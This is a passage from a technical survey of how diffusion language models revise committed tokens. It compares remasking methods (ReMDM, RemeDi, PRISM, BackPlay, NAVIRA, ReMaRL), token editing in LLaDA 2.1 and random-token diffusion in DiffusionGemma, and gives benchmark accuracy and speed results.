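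The measurements in *The Flexibility Trap* remain valid for low-confidence remasking, LLaDA's default, as do the results of JustGRPO. Ni and colleagues also tested the entropy and margin rules on HumanEval. Both had better pass@k than low-confidence remasking but worse than left-to-right order. If their code chose positions before sampling, as these rules normally do, discarded samples cannot explain the remaining gap. In that case, order may have a smaller effect of its own, at least on code.

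Neither paper measures the entropy of connectives under top-probability selection. If it were just as low there while pass@k stayed high, entropy degradation would be real but mostly harmless. The reply's pass@k results come from blocks of 32 positions at a temperature of 0.6, so they don't show whether top-probability selection would match left-to-right order in much longer blocks. Both papers measure pass@k when decoding one token per step, on models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Parallel decoding adds the independence error, which could make answers more varied but also more often wrong.

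### Variety in ordinary text

Pass@k applies only to problems with a checkable answer. For ordinary text, Zhang and colleagues compared ten diffusion models with ten autoregressive ones, all of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts from web pages. On average, the diffusion models used a narrower range of three-token sequences, and their neighbouring sentences were closer in meaning. Their texts also differed more in meaning from one another, but these were answers to different prompts, so the result does not show that a diffusion model gives more varied answers to the same prompt.

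To find the causes, they trained eight small models whose training tasks ranged step by step from autoregressive to masked diffusion, and decoded all of them from left to right. The models with bidirectional attention produced more varied texts, with neighbouring sentences closer in meaning. All eight used about the same range of tokens, so the narrower range in the larger diffusion models probably comes from decoding. Low-confidence remasking increased variety of meaning on web text but reduced it on children's stories.

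*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that trained one model of each kind on the same children's stories and drew 1,000 texts from each. Of the autoregressive texts, 99.8% began with "Once". Only 3.3% of them had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93.4% of the diffusion texts. Over the whole texts, variety was almost equal, with 27.5% of two-token sequences distinct for the autoregressive model and 29.7% for the diffusion model. The diffusion texts often started in the middle of a scene and contained more grammatical errors. Vicentino gave the diffusion model a higher starting temperature and a repetition penalty, so the difference in openings does not come from the training method alone.

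## Masking committed tokens again

A basic masked diffusion decoder never changes a committed token, even under low-confidence remasking. If it combines "They sell" and "She sells" and commits "She sell", every later prediction is conditioned on that error.

Remasking turns a committed token back into a mask, so that the network can predict it again once more of the text is filled in. It helps most when decoding uses few passes through the network. Shibaev, Biktimirov and colleagues (2026), in *ReMaRL*, trained a decoding policy for LLaDA that scored 50.0% on GSM8K with eight passes. When they trained the policy without remasking, it scored 38.3%. With a hundred passes or more, remasking helps only a little, and on code it can lower scores.

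### Remasking on schedule

A decoder that remasks tokens must also fill more masks, or it will never finish. Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, worked out how many. Let a be the share of positions visible now, b the share that should be visible after the next step, and s the probability of remasking each committed token. The decoder keeps a share (1 − s)·a, so the rest of b has to come from the positions that are masked now, which make up 1 − a of the text:

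> newly filled share = b − (1 − s) · a
>
> probability of filling a given mask = (b − (1 − s) · a) / (1 − a)

For example, if a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and s = 0.1, the decoder remasks 5% of all positions and keeps 45%, so it has to fill another 15% to reach 60%. Half of the positions were masked, so it fills each with probability 0.15/0.5 = 0.30. Without remasking, the probability would be 0.20.

The sampler can't fill more masks than there are, so s can be at most (1 − b)/a, which is 0.8 in the example. At that limit, it keeps the tokens at only 10% of the positions and fills every mask. In the last step b is 1, so the limit is zero and an error committed there is final.

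This method, ReMDM, works with a network that has already been trained. At every step, the expected share of masks is the same as in ordinary decoding, and Wang and colleagues show that the training loss for the new process differs only in how it weights the masking levels. Decoding still differs from training in one way, because some visible tokens in a half-written answer may be wrong, while those in training are always correct.

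They tested ReMDM on a small model of web text that writes 1,024 tokens. Their main measure was MAUVE, which compares a set of generated texts with a set of human ones and is close to 1 when the two are alike:

| Steps | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remasking | 0.015 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| ReMDM | 0.057 | 0.216 | 0.350 | 0.403 | 0.610 | 0.656 |

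The methods in each column use the same number of steps, so the gain doesn't come from extra computation alone. Ordinary decoding stops improving after 1,024 steps, at which point it already commits about one token per step. ReMDM continues to improve, but even with 4,096 steps it scores lower than an autoregressive model with the same architecture, which reaches 0.760 in 1,024 steps.

In runs of 1,024 steps or more, the decoder first fills 90% of the text without remasking. It then holds that level for half of the steps, remasking with s = 0.02, before it finishes. During the hold, it remasks each position about 9 times on average in the 1,024-step run and 37 times in the 4,096-step run.

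The gains on LLaDA are much smaller. Wang and colleagues report a rise from 45.2% to 46.1% on Countdown, with answers of 32 positions. *Don't Settle Too Early* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ReMDM raised LLaDA's score on GSM8K from 78.3% to 81.4% but slightly lowered its scores on MATH, HumanEval and MBPP. Shibaev and colleagues tested a version that uses two passes per revision and counted both. On GSM8K it scored 37.7% with 128 passes and 31.6% with 256, and plain confidence-based decoding got the same scores with half as many passes.

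### Why confidence is a poor error detector

The simplest form of ReMDM chooses which tokens to remask at random. If 5% of the tokens are wrong, then on average 19 out of 20 remasked tokens will have been correct.

A sampler can remask the tokens to which the network now gives a low probability, but nothing in training makes the probabilities at visible positions accurate. The training loss counts only masked positions, as Meshchaninov, Shibaev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion*. Visible tokens in training are also always correct, and a network that gave each of them a probability of 1 would have no higher loss. When Meshchaninov and colleagues generated web texts of 512 tokens, two methods that rely on these probabilities did worse than random remasking.

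One variant of ReMDM instead stores the probability each token had when the decoder committed it. This is a genuine prediction, but it goes out of date as the decoder fills in other tokens. If the decoder commits "Rhine" with a probability of 0.6, the stored value is still 0.6 after "Black Sea" appears later in the text.

A better check is to mask the token, run the network, and see how probable the token is given everything else. This takes one pass per token, so checking a 256-token answer takes 256 passes. Trained detectors are meant to give a similar estimate for all tokens in one pass.

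### What the detector learns from

Training a detector requires examples of errors, and the methods differ mainly in where those examples come from. In the training sentence "The Danube flows into the Black Sea", replacing "Danube" with a random token might give "The carburettor flows into the Black Sea", which is easy to spot. The model's own mistakes are harder to spot because they are more like "The Rhine flows into the Black Sea".

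RemeDi, which Huang and colleagues built from LLaDA, learns to detect wrong tokens by training on text that contains random ones. A second stack of Transformer layers gives each position a score. Training masks a share t of the tokens and replaces each remaining token with a random one with probability 0.4·t·(1 − t). At t = 0.5, half of the text is masked and another 5% is wrong. The target score is 1 for a correct token and 0 for a wrong one. For a mask, the target is the probability that the model gives to the right token.

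At each step, RemeDi ranks all positions by score, keeps the highest-ranked ones visible and masks the rest. The number of visible positions rises steadily, so remasking adds no steps. Training takes a lot of compute, though, because it updates the whole model, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning.

RemeDi scores 89.1% on GSM8K and 73.2% on HumanEval, compared with 78.3% and 45.7% for LLaDA. Most of that difference has little to do with remasking. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same starting model with and without it, under the same training configuration:

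| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 80.3 | 34.7 | 41.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.1 | 40.1 | 48.2 | 43.4 |
| Fine-tuning with remasking | 83.6 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 44.0 |

Remasking adds between 0.5 and 2.6 points, and the gain on HumanEval is three problems. In a separate reinforcement learning test with 64 steps per answer, the version with remasking scored one point higher on GSM8K than an earlier method without it. RemeDi remasks more tokens on harder problems, from about 9 per block of 32 on the easiest MATH-500 problems to 14 on the hardest.

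PRISM, which Jaeyeon Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a small scoring head on the model's own predictions. Training masks a few more tokens in a partly masked text, has the model fill them in, and labels each new token right or wrong by comparing it with the original. The head learns from these labels to estimate the probability a token would have if its own position were masked, which is what the slow check computes. PRISM trains the head together with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the model. One pass gives both the scores and the next predictions.

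Meshchaninov and colleagues leave the model frozen. Their detector, G-Star, evaluates a complete draft that the model has generated from a partly masked text. They hide from it which tokens were visible beforehand, because those tokens are always correct in training and the detector would otherwise learn never to flag them.

Their sampler without the detector is ReMDM with s = 1 − b, which in the earlier example would keep 30% of the positions and newly fill another 30%. They also found that remasking from the first step often produced degenerate text, because the model kept filling many blanks from a few scattered words. The sampler worked best when roughly the first 70% of the run used ordinary decoding.

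The detector helped most with 64 to 256 steps. With more steps, random remasking eventually catches most errors. Scoring the drafts adds about 50% to the running time at a given number of steps, but G-Star with 128 steps still gave better perplexity and diversity than random remasking with 512, and took 3.4 seconds instead of 9.2.

On Dream, G-Star used a tenth of the steps for remasking without increasing the total. It gained 0.1 points on GSM8K, 1.2 on HumanEval (two more problems solved), 1.4 on MBPP and 2.9 on IFEval. The detector needs extra passes to score the drafts, so these comparisons are not quite at equal computation.

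### BackPlay and the test at equal cost

A wrong token often looks reasonable when the decoder commits it and suspicious only later. *BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds this delay into its training examples. It masks a text heavily, leaving, for example, "The □ flows into □ □ Sea", and the model might predict "Rhine" for the first blank. It then puts "Rhine" into a less heavily masked version in which "Black" is visible, and trains the detector to mark it as wrong. PRISM's errors, by contrast, come from a text only slightly more masked than the one its detector is given.

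The detector is a three-layer Transformer with about 600 million parameters, which reads the internal features of a frozen LLaDA. Liu and colleagues trained it on the same 500,000 examples that they had used to fine-tune the model, separately for mathematics and code. In use, it follows four rules:

1. Remask only at every fourth step, so that new context can build up in between.
2. Remask at most two tokens at a time (the remasking budget).
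3. Remask a token only if its estimated probability of being wrong is above 0.75 (the threshold).
4. Skip the last few remasked positions, on a list with room for about four.

The fourth rule prevents repeated rollback, in which the detector rejects a token, the model writes it again because nothing around it has changed, and the detector rejects it again.

Remasked tokens need filling again, which adds steps. At one token per step, the decoder fills four tokens between corrections and may remove two, so decoding can take up to twice as long. A fair test therefore has to compare equal numbers of passes. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent, with the average number of passes in brackets. The last column estimates by linear interpolation what decoding without remasking would score with as many passes as BackPlay used:

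| Tokens per step | No remasking | BackPlay | No remasking, same passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4 (160) | 76.7 (246) | – |
| 2 | 70.3 (78) | 74.3 (109) | 72.2 |
| 3 | 61.3 (52) | 70.8 (66) | 66.0 |
| 4 | 56.2 (40) | 67.5 (50) | 60.5 |
| 5 | 47.7 (37) | 59.5 (40) | 55.6 |

When the decoder commits several tokens per step, BackPlay gains 4 to 12 points in comparisons at the same number of tokens per step. The gain is about 2 to 7 points at the same number of passes, so roughly half of the apparent benefit comes from extra computation. At one token per step, BackPlay gains 1.3 points and uses 54% more passes.

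The results on code are clearer. On HumanEval with three tokens per step, BackPlay raised accuracy from 24.4% to 33.3%, with an average of 41.5 passes both with and without remasking. On MBPP, it reached 40.0% in 70 passes, while the decoder without remasking took 119 passes to reach 39.8%.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the detector's scores with random numbers. At two tokens per step, random remasking scored 72.0% on GSM8K in 156 passes, compared with 70.3% without remasking. But simply committing one token per step scored 75.4% in 160 passes. Slower decoding therefore helped more than random remasking here, whereas it had stopped helping in the MAUVE results for ReMDM.

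In another control, they trained the detector on random tokens instead of the model's errors. With this detector, the model scored 58.4% on GSM8K at four tokens per step, only 2 points above no remasking. It used hardly any extra passes, so the detector probably found little to remask. This suggests that training on random errors prepares a detector poorly for real ones. The control doesn't reproduce RemeDi, however, which also trains the model and scores positions differently.

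Freezing the model may also help a little. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the frozen version scored 63.5% on GSM8K with remasking, while the version trained together with the detector scored 62.6%, a difference of about 11 problems out of 1,319.

### When correction turns into repetition

*NAVIRA* (Fomenko, Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues, 2026) identifies two problems with how PRISM uses its scores. Suppose the text is "The Rhine flows into the □ Sea" and PRISM flags "Rhine" as a mistake. The same pass also predicts the word in the blank, and that prediction still depends on "Rhine". The decoder may therefore write "North" in the same step that it removes "Rhine".

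NAVIRA uses two passes per step, the first to choose which tokens to remask and the second to predict new tokens after those are masked. It needs no training beyond PRISM's, but for the same computation it can take only half as many steps.

The other problem is that PRISM always remasks the tokens with the lowest scores, and these are often the same positions again and again. A low score can also mean that a correct token is rare, such as an unusual name. Repeated remasking then replaces it with something more ordinary. NAVIRA can instead choose positions at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores:

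> P(remask position i) ∝ exp(−scoreᵢ / τ)

If two tokens have scores of 0 and 0.5, the first is 12 times as likely to be chosen at τ = 0.2 but only 1.6 times as likely at τ = 1. The best results came from raising τ during the run.

Fomenko and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of passes on a web-text model with 170 million parameters. Each cell gives perplexity under a much larger language model, where lower means more predictable text, and then the entropy of the tokens used, where lower means less variety:

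| Passes | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remasking | 76.3 / 5.66 | 72.2 / 5.65 | 70.0 / 5.62 | 67.0 / 5.62 |
| PRISM | 25.8 / 5.17 | 15.9 / 5.17 | 11.2 / 4.97 | 7.6 / 4.75 |
| NAVIRA, lowest scores | 12.2 / 4.93 | 6.4 / 4.49 | 3.1 / 3.74 | 1.9 / 2.91 |
| NAVIRA, random choice with rising τ | 19.3 / 5.20 | 12.9 / 4.96 | 6.2 / 4.19 | 2.7 / 3.30 |

With 128 passes, remasking makes the text much more fluent but somewhat less varied. With 1,024 passes, the perplexity of 1.9 is suspiciously low. At that perplexity, the larger model needs less than one bit per token to predict the text, which is far more predictable than ordinary prose. Wang and colleagues found that text that only repeats the word "love" has a perplexity of 1.5.

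Ratings from a language model judge confirm the problem. When NAVIRA always remasked the lowest-scoring tokens, its average rating fell from 3.3 out of 10 at 128 passes to 2.8 at 1,024. With random choice and a similar schedule for τ, the rating rose from 3.5 to 3.7. More correction can therefore make a text worse while its perplexity improves. Remasking by entropy or margin reduced variety even faster, which is further evidence against using the model's own confidence. These results all come from one very small model writing without a prompt.

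### Learning from the final answer

Detectors learn to find tokens that differ from a reference text, but a different token isn't always a mistake, and some mistakes don't affect the answer. ReMaRL, which Shibaev and colleagues released in November 2026, learns from whether the final answer is correct. At each pass it does the following:

1. Fill every mask provisionally with the network's most likely token.
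2. Score all positions, including those committed earlier.
3. Keep a fixed number of positions visible, favouring high scores, and mask all the others.

With 256 positions and eight passes, the number of tokens kept rises by 32 with each pass, and the last pass fills any positions that are left. Remasking therefore adds no passes. Each token's score starts as the network's probability for that token at its position, and a policy with about 0.3 million parameters learns a correction to it. The policy takes the network's internal features as input, and the network stays frozen.

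Training used GRPO with groups of eight answers. Each main policy used 32,768 groups, or about 262,000 answers, not counting discarded groups whose answers were all right or all wrong. A separate mathematics policy was trained for each number of passes from 4 to 64. The method needs few distinct questions, though. A policy trained on only four GSM8K and four MATH problems beat the untrained rule.

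The table compares it with decoders that never remask, at equal numbers of passes on LLaDA. The untrained rule is the same procedure without the learned correction, after tuning how randomly it picks positions:

| Passes | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K (%)** | | | | | | |
| No remasking, one block | 12.7 | 37.4 | 43.8 | 37.7 | 31.6 | 33.7 |
| No remasking, blocks of 32 | 20.9 | 31.7 | 45.1 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
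| Untrained remasking | 42.3 | 56.3 | 63.8 | 66.9 | 69.1 | 69.4 |
| ReMaRL | 53.6 | 65.1 | 72.8 | 79.7 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| **HumanEval (%)** | | | | | | |
| No remasking, one block | 13.4 | 17.1 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 34.1 | 44.5 |
| No remasking, blocks of 32 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 10.4 | 20.7 | 37.2 | 43.9 |
| Untrained remasking | 14.2 | 22.6 | 24.2 | 23.2 | 25.2 | 23.0 |
| ReMaRL | 20.7 | 29.5 | 31.7 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.2 |

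Remasking has a large advantage on both tests with 8 to 32 passes, where the decoder commits at least eight tokens per pass on average and independence errors should be common. The lead shrinks as passes are added. On GSM8K, Fast-dLLM's confidence threshold with blocks of 32 scores 77.8% in 52 passes, compared with ReMaRL's 79.7% in 64. On HumanEval, the same rule scores 43.9% in 118 passes and beats ReMaRL by 5 points. On MATH-500, ReMaRL scores 33.3% at 256 passes, below the 36.4% of the best decoder without remasking.

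Only part of ReMaRL's lead comes from correcting tokens. The policy also learned to fill in the beginning of the answer first, without any reward for doing so, which gives it some of the benefit of decoding in blocks. Training the policy without remasking separates the two effects. At eight passes, after half the usual training, this lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 38.3% on GSM8K and from 20.0% to 15.0% on MATH-500.

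The network's probabilities at visible positions detect errors only weakly, but they can still help when there are many errors to find. Without any randomness in choosing positions, the untrained rule scores 42.7% on GSM8K with 16 passes, compared with 37.4% for one block without remasking.

Most remasked tokens come back unchanged. Over 32 passes per GSM8K problem, ReMaRL remasked tokens an average of 673 times, and the decoder wrote a different token only 33 times, or 4.9%. The untrained rule remasked tokens 1,158 times and changed 27. Shibaev and colleagues did not count how many of the unchanged tokens were correct and how many were repeated errors. Remasking a token may still have an effect when the token comes back unchanged, because the network predicts other positions without it in the meantime.

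## Overwriting tokens and starting from random text

Two newer designs can change a committed token without masking it first. Token editing overwrites the token directly, while random-token diffusion starts from random tokens, so any position can change at any step. In practice, both revise far less than they could. On HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, the token-editing model LLaDA 2.1 mini later changed 2.8% of the tokens it had accepted, and the random-token model DiffusionGemma changed 0.27%.

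### How LLaDA 2.1 edits its own text

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, presented the model in February 2026 in two sizes, mini with 16 billion parameters and flash with 100 billion. Both write in blocks. At each step the decoder applies two rules, each with its own threshold:

1. Fill: if a position is masked and its most likely token has a probability above the fill threshold, commit that token.
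2. Edit: if a position already has a token, but a different token is now the most likely one there and its probability is above the edit threshold, overwrite the old token.

Suppose the decoder has committed "Rhine" in "The Rhine flows into the □ Sea" and then fills in "Black". With an edit threshold of 0.5, the decoder can replace "Rhine" with "Danube" if the network now gives "Danube" a probability of 0.7 at the second position. If that probability is only 0.4, "Rhine" stays, however unlikely it has become.

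The edit rule needs good predictions at visible positions, which ordinary masked training doesn't teach. Bie and colleagues therefore trained LLaDA 2.1 on texts with masks to fill and random tokens to correct. They used this mixture in continued pre-training and fine-tuning, then added reinforcement learning.

Editing is meant to increase speed as well as accuracy. If the decoder can repair a bad token later, it can afford to fill masks at lower confidence. LLaDA 2.1 therefore has a cautious quality mode, with a fill threshold of 0.7 and an edit threshold of 0.5, and a speedy mode with a lower fill threshold. Bie and colleagues compared both with LLaDA 2.0, which cannot edit, on 33 tests:

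| | Flash, average score | Flash, tokens per pass | Mini, average score | Mini, tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 2.0 | 72.4 | 3.1 | 63.4 | 2.6 |
| LLaDA 2.1, quality mode | 73.5 | 3.6 | 63.9 | 3.1 |
| LLaDA 2.1, speedy mode | 72.3 | 5.9 | 62.1 | 5.3 |

Speedy mode commits about twice as many tokens per pass as LLaDA 2.0, with a small average drop in score, though the drop is larger on some tests. On BigCodeBench, a test of practical programming, the flash model fell from 41.6 to 37.1. On HumanEval+ it produced 747 tokens a second, or 892 with compressed weights, which lowered the score by three points. Bie and colleagues warn that a very low fill threshold produces stuttering, such as repeated phrases, and recommend quality mode where speedy mode gives poor results in general chat.

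This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing, because LLaDA 2.1 also had further training. In a cleaner comparison from *Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026), LLaDA 2.1 mini scored 86.6% on GSM8K with no correction and 89.5% with editing. Editing also used slightly fewer passes per token, 0.26 instead of 0.28. This fits Bie and colleagues' observation that uncorrected errors lower the model's confidence and slow down the rest of the answer.

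Editing can't make up for very careless drafting, though. Mann and colleagues, whose study of overlapping blocks came up earlier, varied the fill threshold of LLaDA 2.1 mini and averaged the results over eight tests:

| Fill threshold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 55.6 | 62.1 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 68.7 |
| Tokens per pass | 6.0 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.4 |

Below 0.7, accuracy drops sharply even though the decoder can still edit. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 doesn't even save passes, probably because the decoder needs more of them to repair the extra mistakes.

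The decoder normally edits only the current block. Bie and colleagues also tested a version that can return to earlier blocks. On ten tests in speedy mode, this version raised the flash model's average score from 70.7 to 72.7 and lowered the tokens per pass from 5.8 to 5.1. About a third of the gain in score comes from two more correct answers on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems.

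### Where the edit rule fails

The edit rule replaces a token only when a single alternative has a high enough probability. If a token is clearly wrong but several others could take its place, the rule may leave it unchanged. Yao (2026), in *Targeted Remasking*, gives the example "He felt very purple". LLaDA 2.1 mini gives "purple" a probability of 0.00002, but the best alternatives, "sad" and "happy", get only 0.12 and 0.11. Neither passes the threshold of 0.5, so "purple" stays.

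The rule can also remove a correct token. In a reading-comprehension problem whose answer was 857, the decoder had committed the "8" while the other two digits were still masked. The network then gave "6" a probability of 0.64 at that position, so the decoder overwrote the "8" and produced 657. When the decoder instead masked the "8" and filled in the "5" and the "7" first, the network predicted "8" again with a probability of 0.94.

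Yao's other objection is about training. LLaDA 2.1 learns to correct random tokens, but its own mistakes are usually plausible ones. To show the difference, Yao varied one word in the sentence "I went to … and visited the □ Tower" and recorded the model's prediction for the blank:

| Word in the first gap | Prediction for the blank | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| France | Eiffel | 0.97 |
| A mask | Eiffel | 0.82 |
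| banana | Eiffel | 0.33 |
| Japan | Tokyo | 0.91 |

If the right word is "France", a plausible error such as "Japan" makes the model confidently wrong, while a random error such as "banana" only makes it less certain. The BackPlay experiments described earlier are consistent with this, since a detector trained on random tokens marked few tokens for remasking in the model's own text.

*Targeted Remasking* concludes that replacing a suspected error with a mask is always safe, but this example doesn't establish that. With a mask in the first gap, the model still predicts "Eiffel" because that is the most famous tower. If the sentence had been about Japan, masking the correct word would have made the model predict the wrong tower. Whether masking helps depends on how often the masked tokens were wrong. *Remask, Don't Replace* makes the more careful claim that the effect of a mask depends on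 the context and the model.

### Remasking against overwriting

Yao's alternative needs no training. After each fill step, the decoder checks the tokens from earlier steps and remasks any that the network now gives a probability below 0.7. Later steps fill them again. The decoder can remask each position at most three times, and at most half of the eligible positions at once.

This changes both how the decoder finds errors and what it does about them. To separate the two, Yao paired each of several detectors with both actions on the full GSM8K test, using LLaDA 2.1 mini. One of the detectors comes from an earlier method, CORE, which masks parts of the context and looks for tokens whose probability is sensitive to this. The table gives accuracy in percent, with passes per token in brackets:

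| Detector | Overwrite | Remask |
|---|---|---|
| Confident different prediction (the edit rule) | 89.5 (0.26) | 89.8 (0.27) |
| CORE, every eighth step | 87.1 (0.50) | 88.9 (0.46) |
| CORE, every second step | 85.2 (0.64) | 89.4 (0.52) |
| Low probability of the current token | 89.4 (0.26) | 91.1 (0.58) |

Remasking solves more problems than overwriting in every row, but only three more out of 1,319 with the edit rule's own detector. Remasking with the low-probability detector gives the best result, but it takes more than twice as many passes as overwriting.

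Extra passes alone can raise accuracy. Random remasking reached 91.3%, but it needed 2.88 passes per token. Yao also gave token editing more computation by changing its fill and edit thresholds, but its accuracy never matched remasking's, so remasking makes better use of extra passes. When Yao allowed only one remasking per position, the number of passes fell to 0.32 per token, nearly the same as for editing, and remasking's lead on GSM8K shrank to 0.2 points.

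With the same settings, remasking beat editing on 15 of 17 tests but used 2.0 to 3.1 times as many passes. On ten of the tests, the scores differed by less than a point. The largest gain, 3.7 points on HumanEval+, amounts to six problems. On seven tests, remasking needed more passes than an autoregressive model, which uses one per token.

The rule had almost no effect on models without correction training. On GSM8K, Dream's score fell by 0.3 points and the LLaDA base model's rose by 0.1. LLaDA 2.1, by contrast, had to learn accurate probabilities for visible tokens so that it could edit them. Much of the success of Yao's method therefore probably comes from the training that Bie and colleagues introduced for token editing.

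*Targeted Remasking* reports a larger effect, with a lower threshold of 0.3 and one remasking per position. On CMATH, a set of Chinese primary-school math problems, accuracy rose from 82.3% with editing to 88.3% with remasking. Of the 194 wrong answers with editing, 155 had working that reached the right number but a garbled final answer, such as "188" instead of 18. Remasking cut these cases to 91 and left the number of reasoning errors almost unchanged. On HumanEval+, however, remasking lowered the score from 64% to 61%.

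*Remask, Don't Replace* found neither result when it used the same model with different software and settings. Editing scored 92.3% on CMATH and remasking solved only one more problem, but remasking did improve the HumanEval+ score. Bie and colleagues report 95.0% on CMATH for the same model in quality mode. Many of the garbled answers may therefore have come from how the earlier experiment ran the model or extracted its answers.

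### DiffusionGemma has no masks

DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, uses no masks. Google's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes random-token diffusion, although *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) calls it a masked model. The model writes on a canvas of 256 positions that starts full of random tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000.

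To train DiffusionGemma, Google draws a noise level t between 0 and 1 and replaces each token on the canvas with a random one with probability t. The network predicts the original token at all 256 positions, and the loss includes every position. A masked model's input marks the open positions, but DiffusionGemma has to infer from context which tokens are noise, such as "carburettor" in "The carburettor flows into the Black Sea". At t = 0.9, only about 26 original tokens are left among 230 random ones. Leaving the noise unmarked makes the task harder, but it teaches the network to check every token it is given.

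Converting Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma took less than 10% of Gemma 4's training tokens. The model has 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for any one token. Each step of decoding works as follows:

1. The network takes the prompt, the finished text and the current canvas, and predicts a token for every position.
2. The decoder samples a candidate at every position.
3. It ranks the positions by entropy and accepts candidates, starting with the most certain, for as long as the entropy bound described earlier allows, with ε = 0.1.
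4. It puts new random tokens in all the other positions.

In the earlier example with entropies of 0.01, 0.06, 0.40 and 0.51 nats, the decoder would accept three tokens and put a random word in the fourth position. Acceptance lasts only one step. In the next step the decoder chooses a new candidate for every position and repeats the ranking, so an accepted token can be replaced by another candidate or by a random word.

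Filling a position with a random token would normally discard the network's predictions for that position, so the decoder also feeds those predictions into the next step. It averages the vectors that represent the tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and passes the result through a small additional network. If "Danube" had a probability of 0.6 and "Rhine" 0.3, the next step receives a blend mostly of those two words' vectors, even though a random word now stands in that position. The blend never appears in the text, so reading the text may not be enough to follow the model's reasoning.

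The decoder stops when the average entropy is at most 0.005 nats and the most likely tokens are the same as in the previous step, or when it reaches 48 steps. It then outputs the most likely token at every position, whether or not it had accepted one there. An average of 0.005 nats over 256 positions adds up to 1.28 nats, far above the acceptance limit of 0.1, so the decoder can finish a canvas before it has accepted a token at every position. Mann and colleagues found that 0.4% of positions never had a token accepted.

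DiffusionGemma takes about 12 decoding steps on average, with 9 for GSM8K and 17 for programming-contest problems. It produces about 20 tokens per pass, and a pass over the whole canvas takes only 3.2 times as much GPU time as a single-token pass of Gemma 4. For a single user on one H100 GPU, the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives speeds of 1,479 tokens a second for DiffusionGemma and 204 for Gemma 4, or 303 when Gemma 4 drafts several tokens ahead and then verifies them. Gemma 4 is more accurate, and its total output becomes higher than DiffusionGemma's at about 32 simultaneous users.

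These speeds depend heavily on the hardware and software. Mann and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma with publicly available code on two older A100 GPUs and measured 119 tokens a second, even though the model produced slightly more tokens per pass than in Google's tests.

Twelve steps were enough only after a second stage of training, which combined reinforcement learning with training the model to reach the same quality in fewer steps. Before that, with a limit of 48 steps, the model often got stuck repeating the same words. A loop is easy to predict, so the entropy dropped and the decoder stopped as if the text were finished. Being able to change any token doesn't help when the model is confident in the repetition. The second stage removed most of these loops and raised the output from 5 to nearly 20 tokens per pass, though Google still lists occasional stuttering ("the the the") as a known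 problem.

### What each design can take back

| Design | Tokens that can change | What replaces them | When text becomes final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic masked diffusion | None | – | On commitment |
| Remasking | Committed tokens that the decoder selects | A mask, then a new prediction | At the end of the block or answer |
| Token editing (LLaDA 2.1) | Committed tokens with a confident rival | The rival, at once | At the end of the block, unless the decoder may return to it |
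| Random-token diffusion (DiffusionGemma) | Any token on the canvas | A new sample or random noise | At the end of the 256-token canvas |

Google illustrates the last row with an arithmetic problem, 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², and a request to give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the problem, got −25 and added a correction. DiffusionGemma's leading prediction was also −1 at first, but it changed to −15 and then to −25 as the model filled in the working further along the canvas. The whole answer took five steps.

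The trace shows the model's most likely tokens, which the decoder may not have accepted. A masked model's predictions for an open position change from step to step, so the example may show late commitment more than revision. The example also works only because the answer and the working fit on one canvas. In Google's tests with reasoning switched on, outputs averaged about 4,000 tokens, or 16 canvases. By the time the model writes the last canvas, the other 15 are final, and it can correct them only as an autoregressive model would, by writing that it made a mistake.

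Being able to overwrite tokens isn't enough for a model to solve puzzles. Before fine-tuning, DiffusionGemma used about 41 steps per Sudoku and solved none. After fine-tuning on Sudoku, it solved 84.4% in about 11 steps.

### How often accepted tokens change

Mann and colleagues measured how much the two models actually revise. For every token in the answers to the 164 HumanEval+ problems, they compared the first token that the decoder accepted at that position with the one in the finished text. They did the same for their overlapping method, which starts drafting the next block before the current one is finished:

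| | Accepted tokens | Changed later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, normal decoding | 237,496 | 633 | 0.27% |
| DiffusionGemma, drafted early | 42,426 | 839 | 1.98% |
| LLaDA 2.1 mini, normal decoding | 51,520 | 1,441 | 2.80% |
| LLaDA 2.1 mini, drafted early | 26,250 | 1,125 | 4.29% |

In normal decoding, DiffusionGemma changed about four tokens per problem and LLaDA 2.1 mini about nine, although DiffusionGemma's answers were more than four times as long. *Targeted Remasking* found a similar rate for LLaDA 2.1 mini on CMATH, with 12.4 edits in an average answer of 334 tokens.

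The models probably differ because DiffusionGemma has a stricter rule for accepting tokens. LLaDA 2.1 accepts any token with a probability above 0.7, while DiffusionGemma's accepted tokens, excluding the least certain one, must have a combined entropy of no more than 0.1 nats. DiffusionGemma can change any token, but it changes fewer because few of the tokens it accepts later become uncertain. Its revision rate rises sevenfold when it drafts text early, while the text to the left is unfinished, so it can revise accepted tokens when the context changes, though it rarely does in normal decoding.

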